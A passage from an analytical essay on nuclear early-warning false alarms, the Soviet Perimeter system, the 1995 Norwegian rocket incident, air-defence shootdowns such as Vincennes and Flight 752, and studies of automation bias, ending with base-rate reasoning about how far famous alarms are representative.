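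PIR Center disputes this, noting that Petrov gave several reasons for leaving the service, including his wife's health and a record book that he had not filled in on time. His wife's illness and the reprimand could both have contributed. The article itself asserts that the military discharged him for revealing, without permission, what had happened, but it does not say when he did so or to whom. The matter cannot be settled without his service records. If Petrov's version is right, other officers who heard about the reprimand had less reason to contradict the computer the next time.

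Engineers later changed the system's hardware and software to filter out rare reflections. In spring 1984 the Soviet Union also put an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic. It too viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, but from a different direction. Forden and colleagues argue that at least one satellite would then always have a view free of reflections.

They link the new satellite to the September alarm, and PBS says its apparent purpose was to provide a second viewing angle. The alarm may have made the satellite more urgent, but the Soviet Union had already tried putting an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit in 1975. In 1981 it registered seven geostationary positions with the International Telecommunication Union, planning to start using four of them in 1982. The new satellite could also keep watching the missile fields when other satellites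 failed. Sunlight could still blind it, and the Soviet Union did not launch its first satellite designed to pick out missiles against the Earth's surface until 1991.

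## After 1983: Perimeter and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

In the year after Petrov's decision, the Soviet military tested Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. The best evidence suggests that very few people would have decided whether to launch, although some writers describe a machine that could launch the Soviet arsenal without anyone's help.

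### A launch order sent by rocket

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two long-range Soviet missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, identified it as a rehearsal for nuclear retaliation without the leadership. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and US officials had confirmed key details. He gave this sequence:

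1. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message to a special radio station near Moscow. It contained part of the code that normally stops lower commands from launching missiles.
2. The station sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which carried radio equipment.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and broadcast the order.
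4. An SS-18 missile received the order and launched towards a target area in Kamchatka.

The command rockets were meant to transmit launch orders even if an attacker destroyed the cables and radio stations that normally carried them, because a transmitter already in flight would be much harder to stop. The rockets could broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could respond without any action by their local crews, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Pavel Podvig.

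Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting Perimeter, which was in trouble when he arrived. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

### Three conditions and a crew

Perimeter could not simply be left running to wait for an attack. The 2001 chapter lists three conditions for a launch without a direct order from the leader:

- The leader had authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably when sending the preliminary command that prepared the forces to receive a launch order.
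- The equipment confirmed that contact with the leader had been lost.
- Seismic and other detectors recorded nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

If all three were met, a central or reserve command post could launch with its own codes. Podvig adds that a reserve post also had to establish that the General Staff's central command post was gone.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes a further safeguard. If the line to the General Staff still worked and no more signs of attack appeared for a period, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to order a response. If the line was dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person, who might be a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, still had to decide whether to press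 the button.

In other accounts, the crew has less to decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated, which sounds as if the team did little weighing of evidence. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as the National Security Archive summarises it, describes a few military personnel deep underground who could launch the command rockets once the conditions were met. A 2009 Wired article, which did much to spread the popular image of the system, described a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

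These accounts agree that at least one person was involved, but they differ on whether that person was supposed to use any judgment. Podvig says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown.

### The automatic version

Soviet planners considered taking the decision away from the crew. According to the 2001 chapter, the original plan allowed the leader to activate Perimeter after the first warning of an attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically after a set time unless the leader cancelled the process because the warning had turned out to be false. The planners rejected this design partly because they might be unable to stop the countdown. If a communication link had failed, the rockets could have launched even though the leader was alive and had ordered them to stop.

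In a 1985 document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. He wanted the top command to be able to switch the system on in a crisis and notify the adversary. Podvig published the passage on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project website (2006) and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system.

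Perimeter went on duty in the same year as Belyakov's complaint, so it can hardly have been the system he thought was being neglected. The document is better evidence than a later interview, although it cannot show what happened after 1985. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated this way.

The accounts of Perimeter are less independent than they look. Most of the 2001 chapter's description of the command system comes from a later book by Blair, with some details from Yarynich's articles. Podvig's recent paper also relies on Yarynich for the launch conditions. The 1984 test, the command rockets and the broad conditions for launch are fairly well established, but much of the detail comes from a small group of former insiders. No public record shows what instructions the bunker crew had.

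### Why a leader might wait

General Igor Illarionov, an aide to the Soviet defence minister Dmitri Ustinov, said in an interview for the doctoral thesis *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) that neither Khrushchev nor his successor, Brezhnev, wanted to take personal responsibility for a launch decision. He said that gathering the senior officials and reaching a decision would have taken hours, but the missiles would arrive within minutes.

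A leader who received a doubtful warning could launch at once and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk dying before ordering retaliation. With Perimeter, the leader could authorise a reserve command post and then wait without giving up retaliation. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and the conditions for launch would not be met, while after a real attack the surviving forces could still respond.

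How much Perimeter helped depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without it. Podvig argues that they already planned to wait for nuclear explosions, in which case Perimeter mainly made that plan more workable. Illarionov, however, said that a 1969 meeting led to the formal adoption of a "retaliatory-meeting strike", a form of launch on warning, and the 2001 chapter also described launch on warning as the main Soviet option. If that is right, Perimeter gave leaders a much-needed alternative to launching on warning. Podvig's later account deserves more weight because it draws on documents and interviews that were not available for the chapter, but the disagreement is a reason not to be too sure of it.

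Perimeter could reassure the leader in Moscow even if the Americans did not know about it, but it could deter an American attack on the leadership only if they did. Otherwise, they might still believe that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation, which is presumably why Belyakov wanted a notice sent.

### Why critics were uneasy

According to Hoffman, Blair was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to a few people "with so much automation". Blair wrote in 1993 that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that the risk clearly rose in a crisis. This follows from the design, because the leader would activate Perimeter when an attack seemed possible, and activating it removed one barrier to launch.

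A bunker crew would also have had far fewer ways than Petrov to detect an error, because they would have received authority only after losing contact with the people best able to correct them.

The launch conditions gave some protection, but a single event could meet several of them at once. One nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, might kill the leaders, cut the communication lines and set off the detectors. If the leader had already activated the system, a crew might see every condition met although no large attack was under way. The last safeguard would then be the crew's willingness not to launch, and it is not known whether their orders allowed them to hold back. The American research organisation RAND treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main ways that a nuclear war could start inadvertently.

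The United States had a similar arrangement that relied less on equipment. According to Blair, American commanders could use their advance authority to launch under much the same conditions as Perimeter's. The National Security Archive contrasts American "human safeguards" with a Soviet system that may have minimised them. That contrast is fair for the handling of warnings, but less so for retaliation after the leaders were dead, because both countries had decided to let someone else give the order in that case.

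### A real rocket, 25 January 1995

At about 7:24 a.m. Norwegian time on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off Norway's north-west coast, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than any previously launched there. It flew towards the North Pole and reached an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it and apparently generated an alarm.

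The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, so the Russians could not dismiss the alarm by checking the sensors, as the American officers had in 1979 and 1980. They had to work out what kind of rocket it was and where it was going. A second type of sensor would have been less useful than usual, since a research rocket produces both a hot plume and a radar echo. The Moorestown crew had faced the same problem with an American test missile in 1962.

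Norway had announced the launch in advance, and knowing about it would have been the easiest way to identify the rocket. Its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994, in a letter reproduced by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005). The ministry announced that three rockets, including a four-stage Black Brant XII, could be launched between 5 a.m. and noon on any day from 15 January to 10 February. It also listed the areas where the stages would fall so that ships could avoid them.

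The usual explanation is that the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy before it reached the radar operators. Podvig considers this likely, but he also suggests that someone may have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket was unusually large. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets by then, so another notice may not have seemed important.

The letter was also poorly suited to preventing a false alarm. It gave a range of almost four weeks instead of a launch time, and it did not state how large the rocket was or how high it would fly. It ended with a statement that the embassies did not need to reply, so Norway could not know whether the warning had reached the right people. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

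### Yeltsin's briefcase

The alarming version of what happened next comes largely from a Washington Post article by Hoffman, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1998). The rocket's last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch. Radar operators alerted Moscow, and within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear command briefcase, according to the part of the article reproduced in RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018). Hoffman wrote that Russian strategic forces went on heightened alert, and that these moments may have been among the most dangerous of the nuclear age. Russia Matters, which collects accounts of the episode, quotes an American expert who wrote that a global nuclear war "almost started by mistake".

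Yeltsin himself is the main source for the briefcase's use. According to the Nuclear Museum, he announced the next day that he had used it for the first time, had contacted the Defence Ministry and his commanders, and had followed the missile's path from beginning to end. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert", but not a full strategic one.

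Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase. He found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals that day. He cites a message from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Yeltsin may have turned that demonstration into a more dramatic story. A president also has an interest in appearing to have been in command.

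The first public reports were unreliable too. On the day of the launch, the Russian news agency Interfax quoted a defence source as saying that Russia had shot the missile down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the commotion briefly unsettled currency markets. Hours after the story proved false, unnamed Defence Ministry sources still said it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been meant to test Russia's radars.

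The alarm probably reached a command centre in Moscow, but the evidence that Yeltsin considered retaliation is weak. Podvig argues that even if Yeltsin did join an emergency call, he and his commanders could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage. There is no account of them doing so.

The 2001 chapter is somewhat less reassuring about the procedure, because it allows for an attack signal based on radar alone, which could make a launch order possible. But it suggests that such a signal would need stricter criteria and longer tracking than one that began with a satellite. Longer tracking would have helped in this case, because the rocket was flying away from Russia.

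No officer is known to have played the role in 1995 that Petrov played in 1983. The available accounts suggest that the Russians kept tracking the rocket until its course made an attack implausible. They had to interpret the tracking data correctly, but nobody had to decide that the warning system was wrong.

Relations between Russia and the West were also good. In Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015), the physicist Theodore Postol argued that the same alarm would be far more dangerous in a crisis. Officers could read the rocket's path just as easily, but they might be less willing to wait for that data.

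Russia may now also have less evidence to work with. Forden and colleagues argued that the most important job of American warning satellites had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched missiles. In December 2025 Podvig reported that only one Russian warning satellite appeared to be working, though he later wrote that the satellites "may not be dead yet". Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed for using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data on a missile launch against its territory. Podvig thinks this may be meant partly to keep adversaries uncertain, but warns that actually adopting launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

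## When operators trusted a false warning or dismissed a true one

None of the false alarms between 1960 and 1995 led to a fatal response, and they cannot be used to estimate how often people dismiss a true warning. Official inquiries into five other incidents provide some evidence on both kinds of error. Most of these incidents occurred in air defence, where a crew may have less than a minute to decide and can fire its own weapons.

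### The radar report at Pearl Harbor

At 7:02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, a large blip appeared on an American army radar at Opana, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. It was the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, 183 aircraft according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The two privates at the radar, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, reported it to the army's information centre by telephone, though accounts differ on which of them made the call. Monmouth Timeline, a local history website, quotes Lockard as calling the flight "the largest I have ever seen on the equipment".

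Lieutenant Kermit Tyler testified in the U.S. Congress' *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack* that the operator told him at about 7:20 of what seemed to be a large number of aircraft. Tyler thought they were probably friendly and replied, "Well, don't worry about it." The first bombs fell at 7:55, according to DocsTeach, an educational website. In less than three hours, the attack caused more than 2,400 U.S. casualties and destroyed or badly damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships.

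Tyler wrongly dismissed the radar warning because he knew that a group of American B-17 bombers was due that day. The National Archives confirms that he took the radar signals for them. The reported size of the flight might have made him doubt this, although it is unclear whether he knew how many bombers to expect. The Moorestown crew made the opposite mistake in October 1962, when they took a satellite for a missile because nobody had told them to expect the satellite.

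He had about 35 minutes, plenty of time to make a telephone call, but few people were around to help him. It was his second day of training as an observer, and the staff who plotted aircraft positions had left a few minutes earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. The army still ran its Oahu radars only for training, and on Sundays only from 4 to 7 a.m., so the report arrived after the warning system had in effect closed for the day.

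Tyler told Congress, "perhaps I should have done something." He could have passed the report to a superior without believing an attack was under way, and the superior could have asked about the bombers. After Tyler dismissed the report, nobody looked for more evidence.

### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's new combat system, Aegis, combined a long-range radar with computers and displays. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's data tapes show the airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

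About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship had heeled sharply when it turned hard at 30 knots to use the other.

The confusion began with identification friend or foe (IFF), a military system that queries an aircraft's transponder and receives a code in reply. Flight 655 was sending a civilian code, but early in the flight an operator briefly received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airport that the airliner had just left, and the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically, so the code may have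 come from a military aircraft on the ground. The military code never reappeared, and the ship's main radar system showed only the civilian one. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

The error about altitude is harder to explain. A crew member repeatedly announced over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. He later said, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude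 in real time.

Navy medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of an attack may reject information that does not fit. This explanation is plausible but hard to test after the event. The misreading is well established, because the tapes recorded what data each console could show and which buttons the operators pressed.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent changed the outcome. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last such report "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, because it began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided. By then Rogers knew that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading towards him and had not answered repeated warnings.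 Crist put the false reports earlier, in the last minute and 40 seconds, which would have given them more time to influence Rogers.

Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway. But the crew's mistake had reached the top of the American military without anyone correcting it. Crowe at first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

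Rogers had permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited because it was not emitting radar signals. Nobody used the extra time to compare the spoken reports with the altitude on the consoles. Another American ship, USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner, and its data later agreed with the tapes.

### A drill in Hawaii

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with a drill, not a faulty sensor. According to preliminary findings by the US Federal Communications Commission, reported by MPR News (2018), a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m., during a shift change, by telephoning the officers coming on duty. The drill message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", and one officer believed them. About two minutes after the drill began, the officer sent a statewide alert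 warning of an incoming ballistic missile and telling people to take shelter immediately.

The FCC found that the officer who sent the alert sincerely believed the threat was real and had not simply chosen the wrong item from a menu. The drill message included instructions indicating that it was a test, but the officer failed to hear or understand them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The two shift supervisors had misunderstood each other, so nobody was properly supervising the drill. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert before it went out, although a colleague could have checked it in seconds.

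Staff realised the mistake very quickly, the FCC told Congress, but correcting it took much longer. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself. It had prepared a message for a missile attack but apparently had no equally quick way to withdraw it. In the American alerts of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, commanders could recall fighters and tell bomber crews to shut down their engines.

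### Two crews that trusted their displays

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and followed their rules for self-defence.

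The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, though it was working as designed. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising general types of threat and gave too little attention to identifying false alarms.

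The checks that could have exposed the error were not working. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not detect. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery and had a poor picture of other aircraft in the area.

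If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it kept descending and its path changed. But the crew had no way of knowing this, and thought a missile was about to hit them.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had again misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

An Iranian crew also trusted a false display on 8 January 2020, but a person had caused the error. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that American troops used, and expected the United States to strike back. It put its air defences on highest alert and moved missile launchers close to Tehran's international airport, but kept most of its airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from the airport at 6:12 a.m. About two and a half minutes later, a launcher operated by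 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired at it, and again 30 seconds later. All 176 people on board died.

According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the crew had not realigned the launcher with north after moving it. Directions on the display were therefore wrong by 107 degrees, which Iran's final report changed to 105. The airliner was approaching from the south-east but appeared on the display to be coming from the south-west. The operator identified it as a threat, and an Iranian general later said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile.

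The general also said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. In the official timeline, about 45 seconds passed between detection and firing. The operator tried to notify a coordination centre about 20 seconds before he fired, but his message did not get through.

The centre was an independent check because it had approved the flight's departure. The airliner's transponder was also working normally. Under the procedure, an operator who could not reach the centre was not authorised to fire, and the passengers would have lived if this operator had followed that rule.

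Canada, which lost 55 citizens, placed more blame on the operator's superiors. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) notes that nine flights had left the airport earlier that day, four of them after the time Iran says it moved the launcher. On a misaligned display, those four would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The Canadian investigators therefore thought the operator's commanders had very likely missed many chances to notice the fault. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to call the centre.

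Canada was in a bitter dispute with Iran and based part of its analysis on classified information, which outsiders cannot check. But its argument about the earlier flights is sound if the launcher was on at the time. Iran claimed the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which Canada thought unlikely during such a high alert. Iran has not released the evidence that could settle the question, and its account blames a small crew.

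### How air defence differs from nuclear warning

The failures in air defence cannot be used to estimate how often nuclear warning officers would fail, because the two jobs are very different.

Air-defence crews control their weapons, so Rogers and the Patriot crew could decide to fire within minutes. Officers at NORAD or at Petrov's satellite centre could only send an assessment to others.

Air-defence crews also have to identify a real object. A second radar would have confirmed that something was flying towards the Patriot battery or the Iranian launcher, but the crews needed to know what it was, for example from a transponder code or a flight plan. In the nuclear false alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 there was no missile, so a second kind of sensor would eventually have shown nothing. The nearest nuclear equivalent to the air-defence cases is the Norwegian rocket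 of 1995, a real object that Russian radar detected correctly.

Real attacks are also much more common in conventional war. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987, and Iranian jets had fired missiles at a tanker there five months before the Vincennes fired. Rogers therefore had more reason to expect an attack than a nuclear warning officer has, since no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack.

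An air-defence crew that waits too long may die, whereas a nuclear power that waits may lose many of its weapons and leaders but can still retaliate if enough forces survive. This makes waiting a better choice in nuclear warning than it usually is for a missile battery, and a mistaken nuclear launch would also do far more harm.

The incidents are more useful for showing how people come to believe false information. Nuclear warning officers also depend on computer classifications, colleagues' reports and communications that may fail in an emergency. Experiments can study some of these problems separately.

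### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

In a study published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a simple flight simulation. They asked 80 students to monitor a set of gauges and respond to certain events. Half of the students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the other half had only the gauges. The experimenters told the students that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not.

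When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. The Vincennes officer similarly ignored the altitude in front of him, but he was trusting colleagues instead of a computer.

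In a later study with Rosenblatt, the same researchers found that warning participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error about as often as people working alone, which suggests that a second officer may help little if both watch the same display. In Hawaii, a second officer would have helped only if that officer had understood the drill message correctly.

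Those experiments used simple tasks and had no serious consequences. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a study that was closer to military identification, based on a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

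In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and participants' self-confidence also mattered. The study measured people's knowledge of AI but did not assign it at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. Participants were also members of the public, without a crew's training or its fear of being hit.

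More recent studies have tested professionals, mostly in medicine. In a 2025 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

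The same year, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors trained in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received unaltered advice. Training did not fully protect them from the errors, although the trial could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

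These studies do not show that people should overrule machines more often. Rosbach's pathologists would have lost most of the benefit if they had ignored the AI. The important skill is telling good advice from bad, and an experiment that tests only bad advice cannot measure it, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### When overruling works

The five incidents differ in what was wrong and in how easily someone could have discovered it.

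| Incident | What was wrong | Time to decide | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | The officer's judgment | About 35 minutes | A call about the expected bombers, with few staff on duty |
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew's reports of identity and altitude | About 4 minutes, with under 1 for the final choice | Altitude on nearby consoles |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The computer's classification | About 1 minute | None that worked |
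| Hawaii, 2018 | The officer's understanding of a drill | About 2 minutes before the alert | A colleague, but no rule required one |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A display that the crew had misaligned | About 45 seconds | A coordination centre that the operator could not reach |

Following a procedure exactly is much safer when it calls for a reversible step, or for no action until someone confirms the threat. In June 1980 SAC's controller twice followed a crude instruction without lasting harm, because it only required him to send crews to their aircraft. The Patriot crew also followed its rules, but killed two allies. The Iranian operator broke his rules and killed 176 people, so obedience alone does not explain which decisions turned out well.

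Independent evidence seems to matter most. The officers who rejected the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could see data that came directly from the sensors. The Vincennes crew had equally good evidence on their consoles but did not use it, so a crew also needs someone whose job is to look at the evidence, as SAC's controller did after the rules changed in 1980. Orders to use judgment cannot be expected to help much when a crew has no such evidence, as in Kuwait.

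A good reason for doubt should also fit the details of the warning. Petrov noticed that five missiles were far too few for the attack he had been taught to expect. Tyler's explanation accounted for why there were aircraft, but not for how many. Petrov could still have been wrong, so it was important that other command posts kept watching after he reported a false alarm, whereas nobody at Fort Shafter kept watching after Tyler's call.

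Extra time helps only if people use it to check and can then act on what they find. Rogers delayed firing but learned nothing more about the aircraft's altitude. In Hawaii, staff found the error quickly but could not withdraw the alert promptly. The officer on the Vincennes correctly suggested that the aircraft was commercial, but his doubt led no one to check.

Expectations also influenced how people read the evidence. The crews in 1988, 2003 and 2020 were in combat or on high alert, and they interpreted uncertain information as an attack. Tyler was on a quiet Sunday shift in peacetime and found a harmless explanation. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were not expecting an immediate attack either, so their expectations happened to favour the right answer.

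## How representative the famous cases are

In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, people rejected false warnings before anyone ordered a launch. These successes are good evidence about human judgment in general only if they resemble the many alarms that never became famous.

### From thousands of conferences to four

Almost all American alarms ended at the lowest level. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. In the same two periods, duty officers held another 78 and 69 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

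The routine conferences are the best-documented alarms, but they are weak evidence that people correct machines. Every one followed either a physical signal that a sensor had picked up, such as the heat of a rocket, or a change to the sensors. Hart and Goldwater made a separate category for false information from a failing computer or communications device, which caused the June 1980 alerts. NORAD had kept no records of this category.

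*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
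| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh gave three fairly harmless reasons for the almost sixfold rise in conferences about possible threats: sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 may also partly reflect a change in procedure. By the time she wrote, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, so an alarm that had led to a threat assessment conference in 1979 might not have done so in 1983.

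Even these figures are not entirely reliable. NORAD listed two threat assessment conferences for 1978, but Odom told Brzezinski that June that there had already been three. Phillips counted five in 1979 and early 1980 in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War*, while the Senate report lists four. The extra one was the alert of 6 June 1980, which officers resolved at a lower level.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD stopped releasing false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had kept failing after 1980 without causing any alerts. The lack of famous American alarms since then may mean that the system improved, or only that outsiders haven't seen the figures.

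### The same warning in a quiet year and in a crisis

Under Bayes's theorem, an officer's confidence in a warning should depend on how often the equipment gives false alarms and how likely an attack was before the warning.

Suppose faults produce two false displays of a mass attack each year, which is close to the American experience of 1979 and 1980 and probably worse than most years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 percent a year, and that a real attack would always appear on the display. In 100 such years there would be about 200 false displays and one real one, so any particular display would have about a 0.5 percent chance of being real.

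In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 percent. Over 10,000 such days, there would be 100 real attacks and, with equally reliable equipment, about 54 false displays. A display would then mean a real attack about 65 percent of the time (100 out of 154).

A second, independent sensor that detects 95 percent of attacks and shows nothing during the false alarms would miss five of the 100 real attacks. If it shows nothing during a crisis, the chance that the attack is real falls to 5 in 59, or about 8 percent.

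| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, quiet year | Chance of a real attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Display of a mass attack | 0.5% | 65% |
| Display, but a sensor that detects 95% of attacks is silent | 0.025% | 8% |
| Display, but a sensor that detects 50% of attacks is silent | 0.25% | 48% |

In a quiet year, an officer could reject every alarm without checking anything else and would almost always be right. On a day of crisis, the same habit would be disastrous, and the right decision would depend almost entirely on a second sensor. The officers who rejected the famous false alarms worked in conditions much closer to the quiet year, so their success is little evidence of how they would have done in a crisis.

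The last row matters because a sensor can be silent for reasons other than the absence of missiles. It may have broken down, the missiles may not yet be in view, or an enemy may have destroyed it. Barrett and colleagues cite Blair's account that, during a nuclear crisis, NORAD would have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. Silence from a sensor, which reassured officers in peacetime, could therefore have alarmed them in a crisis.

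Blair also wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. A warning from any two of the three was enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as one warning, so a false alarm from a single sensor could supply the second. In the example above, that combination gives only a 65 percent chance of a real attack.

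All these figures depend on the invented starting values. False alarms may become more common in a crisis, as they did at the improvised radars in October 1962, and that would lower the 65 percent. But an officer could not work out by how much in the time available.

### Three trials or 147

A short perfect record can be consistent with a high failure rate. If people fail to reject a false alarm with probability *p*, the chance that they reject *n* false alarms in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common estimate of the highest plausible failure rate is the *p* that makes this chance 5 percent.

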